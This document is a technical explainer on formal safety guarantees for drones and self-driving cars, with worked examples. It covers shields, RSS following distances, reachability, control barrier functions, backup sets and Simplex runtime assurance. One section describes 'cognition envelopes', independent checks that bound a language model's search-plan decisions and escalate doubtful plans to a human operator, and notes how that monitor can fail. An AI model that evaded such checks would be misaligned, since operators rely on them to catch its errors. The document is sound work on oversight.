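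Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rules and a rough model of what can happen after each action. They treat the problem as a game against the surroundings. An action is safe if the agent can still keep the rules from then on, whichever of the outcomes allowed by the model occurs.

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate this with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds to limit wear. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also forces the valve open when the water gets too low. Between these limits, the agent is free to learn which water levels save the most energy.

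Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some surroundings that fit the model. The result therefore depends on the model. If the designers knew only that the inflow was at most 4 litres per second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than about 87 litres. If they assumed a maximum of 2 litres per second and the real figure was 3, the shield would let the agent open the valve at 93 litres and the tank would overflow. The proof does not cover this case, because the game counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the agent.

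Shields of this kind enforce only rules that can be broken at a definite moment. They can enforce "The drone shall land within 20 minutes", which is broken once 20 minutes pass without a landing, but not "The drone shall eventually land", because the drone might still land however long it has been flying.

### A following distance with other drivers in it

If a model of driving allows other drivers to do anything, no action is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car with other cars on every side. If they all steer towards it, it cannot escape, and it can only rule out that situation by staying in the car park. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident,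 though other drivers may still cause one that involves it.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way that others have not given. A driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes these rules as a contract among road users, who all follow them and may assume that others do too. For each type of situation, RSS pairs a condition the car can check in the moment with a response that keeps it safe from then on.

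For one car following another in a lane, the condition is that the gap between them exceeds

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)).

- d is the minimum safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v is the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance.
- u is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
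- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
- B is the most the front car might brake.

This is the toy robot's stopping distance with two changes. The rear car may still be accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and the front car also travels some distance before it stops.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 m during the response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8 = 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The minimum gap is 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

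As long as the gap is larger than this, the rear car is free to accelerate, coast or brake. If the gap becomes too small, the car may do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with permission to drive assertively.

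Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold and the front car does not roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest. This works because the rule never requires a car to speed up. If the car also had to accelerate away from another approaching fast from behind, this could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

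Hasuo notes that the margin by which a car satisfies the RSS inequalities can also serve as a measure of safety. This margin is the robustness of the rule "always keep a gap larger than d". A car whose smallest margin is 7 m scores 7 m.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving software that runs outside the car. Any delay in the connection to that software would presumably count towards the response time, and in the example above, every extra 0.1 s adds nearly 4 m to the gap.

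### How much depends on the assumed braking

The same two cars need very different gaps if only the braking figures change.

| Least braking behind, b (m/s²) | Most braking ahead, B (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 43 |
| 4 | 10 | 48 |
| 4 | no limit | 68 |
| 2 | 8 | 101 |

A wrong figure can cause a crash even when the car obeys the rule. Suppose the rear car keeps 43 m because it assumes B = 8, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and stops after 20 m instead of 25. In the worst case, the gap is 5 m too short and the rear car hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

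Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) criticise RSS on these grounds in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* and list many ways for the braking figures to be wrong. The owner of the front car may have fitted better brakes or tyres. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and in a bend its tyres need some of their grip for steering. Two cars can also brake differently on the same stretch of road, for example when the front car's tyres are on cleared tracks in the snow and the rear car's are on ice just beside them. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and supported the research, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the model.

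Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s for different ranges of braking by each car. The gap is 1.4 m if the rear car brakes at 1 g (9.8 m/s²) or more and the front car at no more than 0.3 g, but 727 m if the rear car is on ice and the front car brakes at 1 g or more. A single figure for all conditions therefore poses the same dilemma as the toy robot's fixed speed limit.

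Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, but the front car can brake at only 3 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, since the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car gains 0.75 m on the front car during its response time, then another 0.9 m before its speed drops to that of the front car. With a gap of 1 m, it would hit the front car before either stopped. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car's braking rate, b, is smaller than the front car's, B. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

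Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They also noted that a car cannot know exactly how hard the one ahead can brake. A car that assumed unlimited braking would have to treat every car in front as stationary, and traffic could not flow. They therefore want regulators to set the figures that a driver is entitled to assume about others, which could differ between robots and people and between dry and icy roads.

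Setting B by law works well for assigning blame. If the legal value is 8 m/s² and somebody brakes at 10, a court can decide who was responsible. But this does not answer the physical objection, because a regulation cannot make a road less icy or stop people from fitting better brakes. The claim that a car "never causes an accident" is therefore partly a legal convention, and showing that it will not crash still requires measurements of real brakes and roads.

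Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into many small parts, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe following distance for the worst case in each. For example, if the car behind brakes at 0.6 to 1 g and the car ahead at 0.7 to 1 g, the safe gap at 25 m/s is about 40 m. The car would be uncertain only about which part it is in, and the proof does not cover that choice.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of scenarios. According to IEEE, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) adds methods for choosing values for the assumptions and checking them.

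Even with the right values, each RSS rule covers only one type of situation, and Hasuo thinks the number of situations is huge. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow. He also suggests making the rules less restrictive, for example by letting a car swerve as well as brake, which would allow smaller gaps.

### Requirements that can bend

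A following distance is a hard limit, but many requirements describe something a vehicle should achieve if it can. Leahy and colleagues observe that there has been less work on specifying reasonable behaviour for when the desired behaviour cannot be achieved. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) presents one attempt, a requirements language that separates invariants, which must always hold, from requirements that a system may temporarily relax to keep the invariants.

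An ordinary requirement uses the word SHALL. RELAX adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO. The engineer also has to name the uncertainty that justifies the flexibility. For a drone that surveys crops, a relaxed requirement could read:

- The drone SHALL take photographs AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 2 seconds.
- ENV (the conditions that matter): the wind over the field.
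- MON (what the drone can measure): its velocity through the air and over the ground.
- REL (how the measurements reveal the conditions): the difference between the two velocities gives the wind.
- DEP (other requirements that this one affects): neighbouring photographs must overlap enough to make a map.

The height limit of 120 m would remain a plain SHALL, because no wind justifies breaking it.

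A relaxed requirement leaves the method open. The alternative is to list every exception in advance, such as "every 3 seconds if the wind exceeds 10 m/s". The worked example in *RELAX*, in which an office synchronises a worker's devices every 30 minutes, shows that each exception adds a branch to a tree of requirements, and that the system can still adapt only in ways somebody foresaw.

Whittle and colleagues give "as close as possible" an exact meaning by using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. A designer might assign a value of 1 to an interval of 2 seconds, 0.5 to 3 seconds, and 0 to 4 seconds or more. The value measures how acceptable an interval would be, not the probability that the drone will take that long.

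This flexibility can allow poor performance. If the drone can manage only one photograph every ten minutes, it still satisfies "as close as possible to every 2 seconds", so the designer needs a hard limit alongside the soft one. Someone also has to choose the fuzzy values, and different choices lead to different behaviour. Whittle and colleagues illustrated the language with smart offices and homes, where missing a target usually matters less than it does in flight.

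Later work has brought similar ideas to vehicles. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) describes an underwater vehicle that follows and inspects a pipeline. When conditions worsen, the software weakens a requirement by only as much as it calculates is necessary, which gives the vehicle more actions to choose from. It strengthens the requirement again when conditions improve. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) uses fuzzy logic for ethical rules, on the grounds that yes-or-no logic is too crude for them.

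### Bounds on a language model's decisions

A search drone can follow every rule about height, distance and speed and still waste its battery searching the wrong hillside. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) proposes bounds for this kind of mistake. A cognition envelope checks whether the evidence and available resources support an AI model's decision. The check is separate from the model because a model reviewing its own plan may repeat any error it made in planning.

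In their system, drones look for a missing person and photograph possible clues, such as a pair of broken glasses on a rock. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that handles images and text, then describes the object, rates its relevance to the missing person and proposes areas to search next. Finally, it decides whether to give the task to the drone that found the clue, to the whole group or to a human operator for review.

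The envelope applies two checks, and only to the proposed search. One estimates how likely the person is to be in each area by multiplying how easily they could have walked there since the last sighting by how strongly people of that kind are drawn to nearby features such as trails and shorelines. A river in the way lowers the first number. The other estimates how much time and battery power the search would use.

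A gate then compares the proposed area with all the others, using its rank and the ratio of its probability score to the best area's. If both are high enough, the gate accepts the plan. If not, but at least one passes a separate threshold for alerts, a human operator reviews the plan. Otherwise, the gate rejects it. The ratio matters because an area can rank second and still be far less likely than the first. The thresholds loosen as the probabilities spread more evenly over the map. This sends more borderline plans to the operator, but it also makes automatic acceptance easier when the probability model is least certain.

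Team members who had not worked on the software wrote ten missions for the tests and based half of them on reports of real searches. Each mission had seven variants, including a distorted clue, an irrelevant clue and clues far from the last sighting. Each variant was run with five elapsed times between 10 and 90 minutes, for a total of 350 tests. The language model correctly judged the relevance of 57 of 60 clues and rejected all ten irrelevant ones. Its misses included a clue partly hidden by a bird and the smoke of a campfire.

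The main results concern the probability check.

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to an operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last sighting | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures apply when the probability model leaves out the new clue. When the researchers added the clue to the model first, the gate accepted more plans in both groups. The gate therefore distinguishes between plausible and implausible places. But the study measured how often the gate approved a plan, not whether the plan would have found anyone. The number of tests is unclear, because the paper gives 350 in its design and 360 in this part of its results.

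Adding the clue also makes the check less independent of the language model, because the probability model uses only clues that the language model has rated as medium relevance or higher. If the language model mistakes a stranger's glove for the missing person's, the probability rises around the glove, and a search there becomes more likely to pass the envelope's check. None of the ten irrelevant clues caused this error, but ten is a small sample. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues list overlapping evidence as an open problem.

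They tested written scenarios in simulation and have not yet flown the complete system. They also did not compare the envelope with a language model that checks its own plans, so the envelope's advantage over self-checking remains a hypothesis. The probability check may also be too slow in the field. It averaged one minute on a server for the largest region, about 66 km², and a small drone carries a much weaker computer.

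## From which states can a vehicle still stay safe?

A vehicle can be within all its limits now and still be certain to break one. Suppose a drone that has to stay inside a geofence is 5 m from the fence and flying straight at it at 20 m/s. If the drone can slow down by at most 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so even under full braking it will cross the fence at about 19 m/s.

The safe envelope leaves out such states. If the drone can only move straight towards the fence or away from it, working out the envelope takes a few lines of algebra. Real vehicles need more complex methods, most of which either give a less certain answer or leave out some states that are in fact safe.

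### The envelope near a geofence

Let d be the distance to the fence, v the speed towards it and b the hardest available braking, 4 m/s². By the toy robot's stopping rule, without the reaction delay, a drone that is flying towards the fence can stay inside as long as

v² ≤ 2bd.

At 100 m from the fence, the highest safe speed is 28.3 m/s. At 25 m it is 14.1 m/s, so a quarter of the distance allows half the speed. A drone that is hovering or flying away from the fence is safe anywhere inside it.

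A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some available control keeps the vehicle in the set from then on. The constraint set, here every state with d ≥ 0, is not control invariant because it includes the drone 5 m from the fence at 20 m/s, which no control can keep inside. The set of all hovering states inside the fence is control invariant, since the drone can keep hovering, but it would be useless as an envelope because it forbids all movement. The largest control-invariant set inside the constraint set is called the viability kernel, and it is the safe envelope. If some control keeps the drone inside the fence for good, the rest of that control does the same from every later state, so the drone never has to leave the envelope.

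A vehicle cannot jump from one state to another, so it can leave a set only by crossing the boundary. Nagumo's theorem uses this fact to test whether a set is control invariant without following every path forever. If the boundary is smooth enough, it suffices to find a control at each boundary point that stops the state from moving outwards. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the theorem to check candidate safe sets.

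For the drone, let h = 2bd − v², which is positive inside the envelope and zero on its boundary. If u is the drone's acceleration towards the fence, h changes at the rate −2v(b + u). On the boundary, full braking (u = −b) makes this rate zero, so the drone slows along the boundary and comes to rest at the fence. Any gentler braking makes h negative. The constraint set fails the test because on its boundary, d = 0, the distance shrinks at the rate v however hard the drone brakes.

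Two limits can be stricter together than when each is considered separately. Suppose the drone can now move in two dimensions and is heading for a corner of the geofence, 100 m from both fences. Each fence on its own allows an approach speed of 28.3 m/s. But if the drone can brake at only 4 m/s² in total, it has at most 2.8 m/s² for each fence when it brakes equally for both, and the limit falls to 23.8 m/s towards each. An engineer who computed a separate envelope for each fence and allowed every state inside both would let the drone approach the corner too fast to stop within the geofence.

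### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general way to compute the envelope. It treats safety as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the vehicle within its limits, and a disturbance such as wind, which acts to push it out. The rules usually favour the disturbance by letting it depend on the controller's current action, though not on future ones. A vehicle that is safe under these rules is also safe in ordinary wind, as long as the wind is no stronger than assumed.

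The result of the game is a value function V, which assigns a number to each state. The number is the smallest margin that the vehicle will have at any time from now on if both sides play as well as they can. The envelope consists of the states where V is zero or more. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the function for a robot that drives towards a wall, and the drone's is the same:

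V = d − v²/(2b) when the drone flies towards the fence, and V = d otherwise.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, V is 10 m, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. If gusts can push the drone towards the fence with up to 1 m/s², only 3 m/s² of braking is left in the worst case. V then falls to −6.7 m, so the state that was safe in still air is no longer safe. At 100 m, the same gusts lower the speed limit from 28.3 to 24.5 m/s. If gusts could push harder than the drone can brake, the envelope would be empty, because a long enough gust would carry the drone over the fence from anywhere.

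For most vehicles nobody can write V down like this, and a computer has to find it by solving an equation:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, c − V } = 0, with V = c at the end of the period considered.

- c is the margin at this moment, which for the drone is the distance d.
- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state.
- H is the rate at which the vehicle's movement changes V when the controller picks the best command and the disturbance the worst push. In symbols, H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w). Here x is the state, w is the disturbance, f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V measures how strongly V depends on each state variable.

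The equation requires both terms in the braces to be at least zero and one of them to be exactly zero. The second term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. Where V is smaller than that margin, the worst moment is still to come, and the first term keeps V constant along the path the two players choose.

The drone's value function passes this check. Over a long period V stops depending on time, so only H and c − V matter. In still air, when the drone flies towards the fence, H is the largest available value of −v − vu/b, which is zero and occurs when the drone brakes fully. When it flies away, V equals d, so c − V is zero.

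The states with V below zero form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a violation within the period considered. If that period is too short, the tube misses some unsafe states. At 30 m from the fence and 20 m/s, the drone cannot stop in time, but under full braking it takes about 1.8 s to reach the fence, so a tube computed for one second would leave this state out. The tube usually stops growing once the period is long enough, and the states still outside it are the safe envelope.

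### Why a grid runs out of room

The standard program stores V at the points of a grid that covers all the states. It first sets V to the present margin c everywhere. It then steps backwards in time, adding H times the step length to V at each point and lowering the result to c wherever it exceeds c. It repeats this until V stops changing.

With 100 grid points for each state variable, the drone on its line needs 100² = 10,000 values, which is trivial. Six variables need 10¹² values, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A realistic drone model has 13 variables for position, orientation, speed and rotation, so it needs 10²⁶ values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, gives this exponential growth as the reason that using the method directly is intractable in most cases. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, with computing times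 of seconds to minutes. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts it at fewer than six.

Faster hardware shifts this limit only slightly. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors. With 31 grid points per variable, it solves a pursuit problem with four variables in 16 milliseconds, which is fast enough to recompute the envelope during operation. With 51 points per variable, the grid has about seven times as many points and the solver takes 222 milliseconds, nearly 14 times as long. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants" and recommend other methods above four variables.

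Describing the problem with fewer variables often helps more. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft at the same height that must stay 30 m apart. Describing both aircraft's positions and velocities takes eight numbers, but four are enough if only the position and velocity of one relative to the other matter. With 50 grid points per variable, this cuts the grid from about 39 trillion points to about 6 million. The simplification fails when a limit depends on where the aircraft are over the ground, as a geofence does.

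### Control barrier functions

Even with a value function or another description of the envelope, the drone still needs a rule for choosing commands. A control barrier function (CBF) limits how quickly the drone may approach the boundary. Letting it fly freely until it reaches the boundary and then braking fully would make the flight rough and leave no room for delay.

The function h has to be zero or more inside the set that the engineer wants to protect, and negative outside it. The controller must choose commands that satisfy

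dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. Under this condition h can never drop faster than h₀e^(−γt), where h₀ is its value at the start, so it never becomes negative. The function counts as a CBF only if some available command satisfies the condition in every state of the set.

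For the drone, h = 2bd − v² and dh/dt = −2bv − 2vu. While the drone flies towards the fence, v is positive, and the condition becomes

−2bv − 2vu ≥ −γh

b + u ≤ γh/(2v)

u ≤ γh/(2v) − b.

At 60 m and 20 m/s, h is 2 × 4 × 60 − 20² = 80. With γ at 1 per second, the highest permitted acceleration is 80/40 − 4 = −2 m/s². The drone must already brake at 2 m/s², although it could wait another 10 m and still stop. The limit tightens gradually as the fence gets closer:

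| Distance at 20 m/s (m) | h (m²/s²) | Highest permitted u (m/s²) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | +6 | No restriction, if the drone cannot accelerate this hard |
| 70 | 160 | 0 | It may not speed up |
| 60 | 80 | −2 | It must brake at half strength |
| 50 | 0 | −4 | It must brake fully |

A safety filter can apply the condition to any nominal controller. It chooses the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the proposed one. If the pilot in the 60 m case asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter changes it to −2 m/s². If the pilot is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. With several motors or directions, the search becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Tonkens and colleagues state that a computer can solve it more than 100 times a second for typical robots.

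The constant γ changes how the drone flies but not which states the method protects. At 60 m and 20 m/s, a γ of 0.5 per second requires braking at 3 m/s², while a γ of 2 per second lets the drone coast. With a higher γ, the method intervenes later and more abruptly, so a delay in the brakes is more harmful.

Finding h is the difficult part. The obvious choice, h = d, does not work for this drone. The rate of change of h is then −v, which does not contain u, so the condition becomes a speed limit, v ≤ γd, and the drone cannot change its speed instantly. A drone flying at that limit would have to brake at γv to stay within it as it approached the fence. With γ at 1 per second, a drone at 20 m/s would need to brake at 20 m/s², five times its maximum.

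Tonkens and colleagues sort candidate functions into four kinds, and each kind has a version for the geofence:

| Candidate h | Kind | Top speed at 100 m (m/s) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12d − v² | Invalid | 34.6 | Assumes braking of 6 m/s², so near the boundary no available command satisfies the condition |
| 8(d + 10) − v² | Unsafe | 29.7 | The drone can obey it and still stop 10 m outside the fence |
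| 4d − v² | Conservative | 20.0 | The drone stays inside but flies more slowly than necessary |
| 8d − v² | Desired | 28.3 | The protected set is the whole envelope |

The value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a good candidate for a CBF. For the approaching drone, V is h divided by 2b, so both lead to the same limit on u. But Derajić points out that value functions often have kinks, where the rate of change that the CBF condition needs does not exist. A kink can occur, for example, where a robot with an obstacle dead ahead can escape equally well to the left and to the right. A value function therefore does not automatically meet the definition of a CBF.

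### Simulating the way out

Engineers can also skip the formula for the envelope and check one state at a time. They need a backup controller and a backup set, a small set of states in which that controller can keep the vehicle safely for as long as necessary. For the drone, the backup controller brakes and then hovers, and the backup set consists of hovering inside the fence. The check has three steps:

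1. Start a simulation from the present state with the backup controller in charge.
2. Run it for a fixed time T and reject the state if the path breaks a limit.
3. Accept the state if the path ends in the backup set.

When the simulated drone is 60 m from the fence and flying towards it at 20 m/s, it stops after five seconds, 10 m from the fence, so the check accepts the state. The check rejects the same speed at 45 m because the drone needs 50 m to stop.

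The accepted states form a control-invariant set. If the drone runs the backup controller for a moment from an accepted state, the rest of the simulated path still leads to the backup set, where the controller can hold it. The next state therefore passes the check too. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this and notes that a longer T enlarges the accepted set. With T at zero, the check accepts only the backup set. With T at three seconds, the drone can slow by only 12 m/s, so the check rejects every approach faster than that, even a kilometre from the fence.

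The accepted set also depends on how good the backup controller is. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², the speed limit at 100 m falls from 28.3 to 20 m/s. The effect is clearer for a fixed-wing drone, which cannot hover. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe circling as a backup set for such aircraft and work out a case with a controller that always turns the same way. Suppose the backup controller always turns left, with a minimum radius of 50 m. A drone flying straight at the fence then needs 50 m of room. A drone flying parallel to the fence, with the fence on its left, needs 100 m because the circle first takes it towards the fence. It would need no room if it turned right. Simulating both turns and accepting the state if either works avoids rejecting safe states for this reason.

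Kim and colleagues found the same kind of waste in simulated motorway driving. The car's own lane was clear, so staying in it was safe, but the backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane two lanes over, and another vehicle occupied the lane between. A filter built on the accepted set left the nominal controller's commands unchanged only 61% of the time, averaged over five trials. A method that also considered starting the backup manoeuvre later never intervened. The 2021 comparison in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* found that a well-chosen backup controller brings the accepted set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems. The two findings are compatible because the motorway manoeuvre was a poor choice for that traffic.

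A computer checks a simulated path only at separate moments. At 20 m/s, checks half a second apart are 10 m apart, so a narrow no-fly strip could lie undetected between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such sampling good enough for most purposes and suggest finer steps or an added margin where it is not. They also warn that a longer simulation is more sensitive to errors, so the extra states accepted with a large T depend on a less reliable forecast.

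The great advantage is that one simulation remains practical when a grid would take too much computation. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) used a model with 13 state variables and a backup controller that slows the drone to below 0.1 m/s. The whole calculation took about 350 microseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller. In one flight the pilot flew at a virtual barrier at 104 km/h and tried to push past it. The drone began to brake 15 m from the barrier and got no closer than 1.7 m. This implies an average deceleration of about 31 m/s², nearly eight times the figure in the geofence example, and the drone tilted almost 90 degrees to brake that hard. In another flight the pilot cut the throttle at a height of 70 m, and the drone stopped its own fall 1.8 m above the ground.

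These flights show that the check works at high speed on very small hardware, but the barrier's position was known in advance and the paper details only a handful of flights. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, have since used backup sets on a much larger aircraft, a modified F-16, because Hamilton-Jacobi methods do not scale to models of such aircraft. In fourteen test scenarios, which included geofences, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

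### Regions of attraction

Control engineers have a much older way to find an invariant set. A controller that steers a vehicle towards a resting state has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it succeeds. To find part of this region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never rises while the controller is running. If the quantity starts below some level, it stays there, so the states below that level form an invariant set.

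Suppose a controller holds the drone at a point 50 m from the fence. Let e be the drone's distance beyond that point, measured towards the fence. The controller commands

u = −0.04e − 0.2v,

which acts like a spring and a damper. The quantity E = v² + 0.04e² changes at the rate −0.4v², so it never rises. At the fence, e is 50 m and E is at least 100. A drone that starts with E below 100 therefore never reaches the fence. The controller also never asks for more than about 2.8 m/s² from these states, which the drone can deliver.

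This proof takes a few lines and covers all future time, but the set of states it proves safe is small. At the holding point, the set allows speeds up to 10 m/s, while the full envelope allows 20 m/s. At 100 m from the fence, it allows only hovering. Hobbs and colleagues explain that stability is a stronger requirement than invariance. The controller has to bring the drone back to one particular point, although safety requires only that the drone stay inside the fence.

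A small region can still serve as the backup set for a simulation, as *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes. A drone 90 m from the fence and approaching it at 20 m/s is outside the region. After three seconds of full braking, it is 48 m away and moving at 8 m/s. E is then about 64, which puts the drone inside the region, so the holding controller can take over. A three-second simulation is enough to accept the starting state, whereas a check that requires the drone to stop needs five seconds.

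### Learned value functions

A neural network can replace the grid. Engineers train it to estimate V from the state or from sensor data, so they don't need a table with a value for every combination of state variables. Derajić trained networks for systems with up to 13 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a network with more than 16,000 inputs for small racing cars. The network learned to avoid collisions, and it also avoided them on tracks it had not seen and on a physical radio-controlled car.

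Underestimating the stopping distance is more dangerous than overestimating it. At 20 m/s, the drone's true stopping distance is 50 m. If the network estimates 55 m, the drone loses 5 m of usable space. If it estimates 45 m, it labels a drone 47 m from the fence as safe, and that drone crosses the fence at about 5 m/s. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that ordinary training favours neither kind of error, so a network can label unsafe states as safe without warning when the arrangement of obstacles is rare. Its average error on test data could still be low.

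One remedy is to build part of the answer into the network. Derajić's networks estimate only how much the vehicle's motion reduces the margin, and the software subtracts this amount, which cannot be negative, from the measured distance. Even a badly trained network therefore cannot label a state beyond the fence as safe, though it can still underestimate the stopping distance. Jang and Xiao train the network to enlarge its safe set from the inside while they search for counterexamples. *ConDR* (2026) also trains the network to err on the side of caution. Such training makes dangerous errors less likely, but a guarantee requires a separate check of the finished network. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) offers statistical methods for this check.

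### What caution costs and what it buys

The last column gives the highest speed that each method allows 50 m from the geofence, where the true limit is 20 m/s.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Top speed at 50 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi on a grid | Covers the worst disturbance within the assumed bounds, apart from grid error | Grows exponentially with the number of state variables | 20 |
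| Control barrier function | Holds if h is valid for the available controls | Small while driving, but someone has to find h | 20 with 8d − v², 14 with 4d − v² |
| Backup set | Every accepted state has a simulated way out | One simulation per check | 20 with full braking, 14 with half |
| Region of attraction | Holds for all future time under one fixed controller | Very small once someone has found a Lyapunov function | 10 |
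| Learned value function | None without a separate check | Long training, then fast | Near 20, possibly above it |

All of these figures assume that the drone can brake at 4 m/s². Suppose a low battery reduces this to 3 m/s². A drone using the full envelope at 50 m from the fence now needs 67 m to stop and crosses the fence at 10 m/s. One limited to 14 m/s stops in 33 m if it brakes as hard as it can. The region of attraction remains valid because its controller never commands more than 2.8 m/s². The more cautious methods give up speed partly in exchange for a margin against model error, but an engineer needs to know how wrong the model may be to judge whether that margin is large enough.

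## How does a supervisor keep an unproven controller inside the envelope?

In runtime assurance, a supervisor sits between the nominal controller and the motors, brakes or control surfaces. It keeps the vehicle inside the computed safe envelope by passing on, altering or replacing each command the controller proposes. Designs differ mainly in how early they intervene and how much of the command they change.

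### Switching while recovery is still possible

The oldest design is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 conference paper and the motto "using simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 article. Simplex has a nominal controller, a backup controller and a decision module that selects which of the two controls the vehicle. Engineers have to verify the backup controller and the decision module, but not the nominal controller.

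Hobbs and colleagues set out the cycle. For the drone near a geofence, it could run ten times a second:

1. The nominal controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts where the drone would be, and how fast it would be flying, one cycle later if it obeyed.
3. If the predicted state is inside the safe envelope, the module passes the command on.
4. If it is outside, the module discards the command and connects the backup controller, which brakes fully.

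Suppose the drone is flying at 20 m/s, from which it needs 50 m to stop, and the nominal controller keeps proposing to hold that speed. At 53 m from the fence, another cycle at that speed would bring the drone to 51 m, so the module accepts the command. At 51 m, another cycle would bring it to 49 m, which is too close to stop, so the module switches and the drone stops 1 m short of the fence. A module that checked only the present state would accept the command at 51 m and switch at 49 m, and the drone would cross the fence at nearly 3 m/s.

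### Handing control back

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control, and a careless rule causes chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. Suppose the engineers add a margin by computing the envelope as if the drone could brake at only 3 m/s². When the drone reaches the edge of this smaller envelope, it brakes at 4 m/s² and gains a little room. The module then accepts the nominal command again, and holding speed for one cycle uses up the room. At 20 m/s, the drone would brake fully for about three cycles and hold speed for one, repeating this pattern every 0.4 seconds.

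Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the backup controller stays active until the vehicle meets a separate condition for release. This can be a minimum time, which control engineers call a dwell time.

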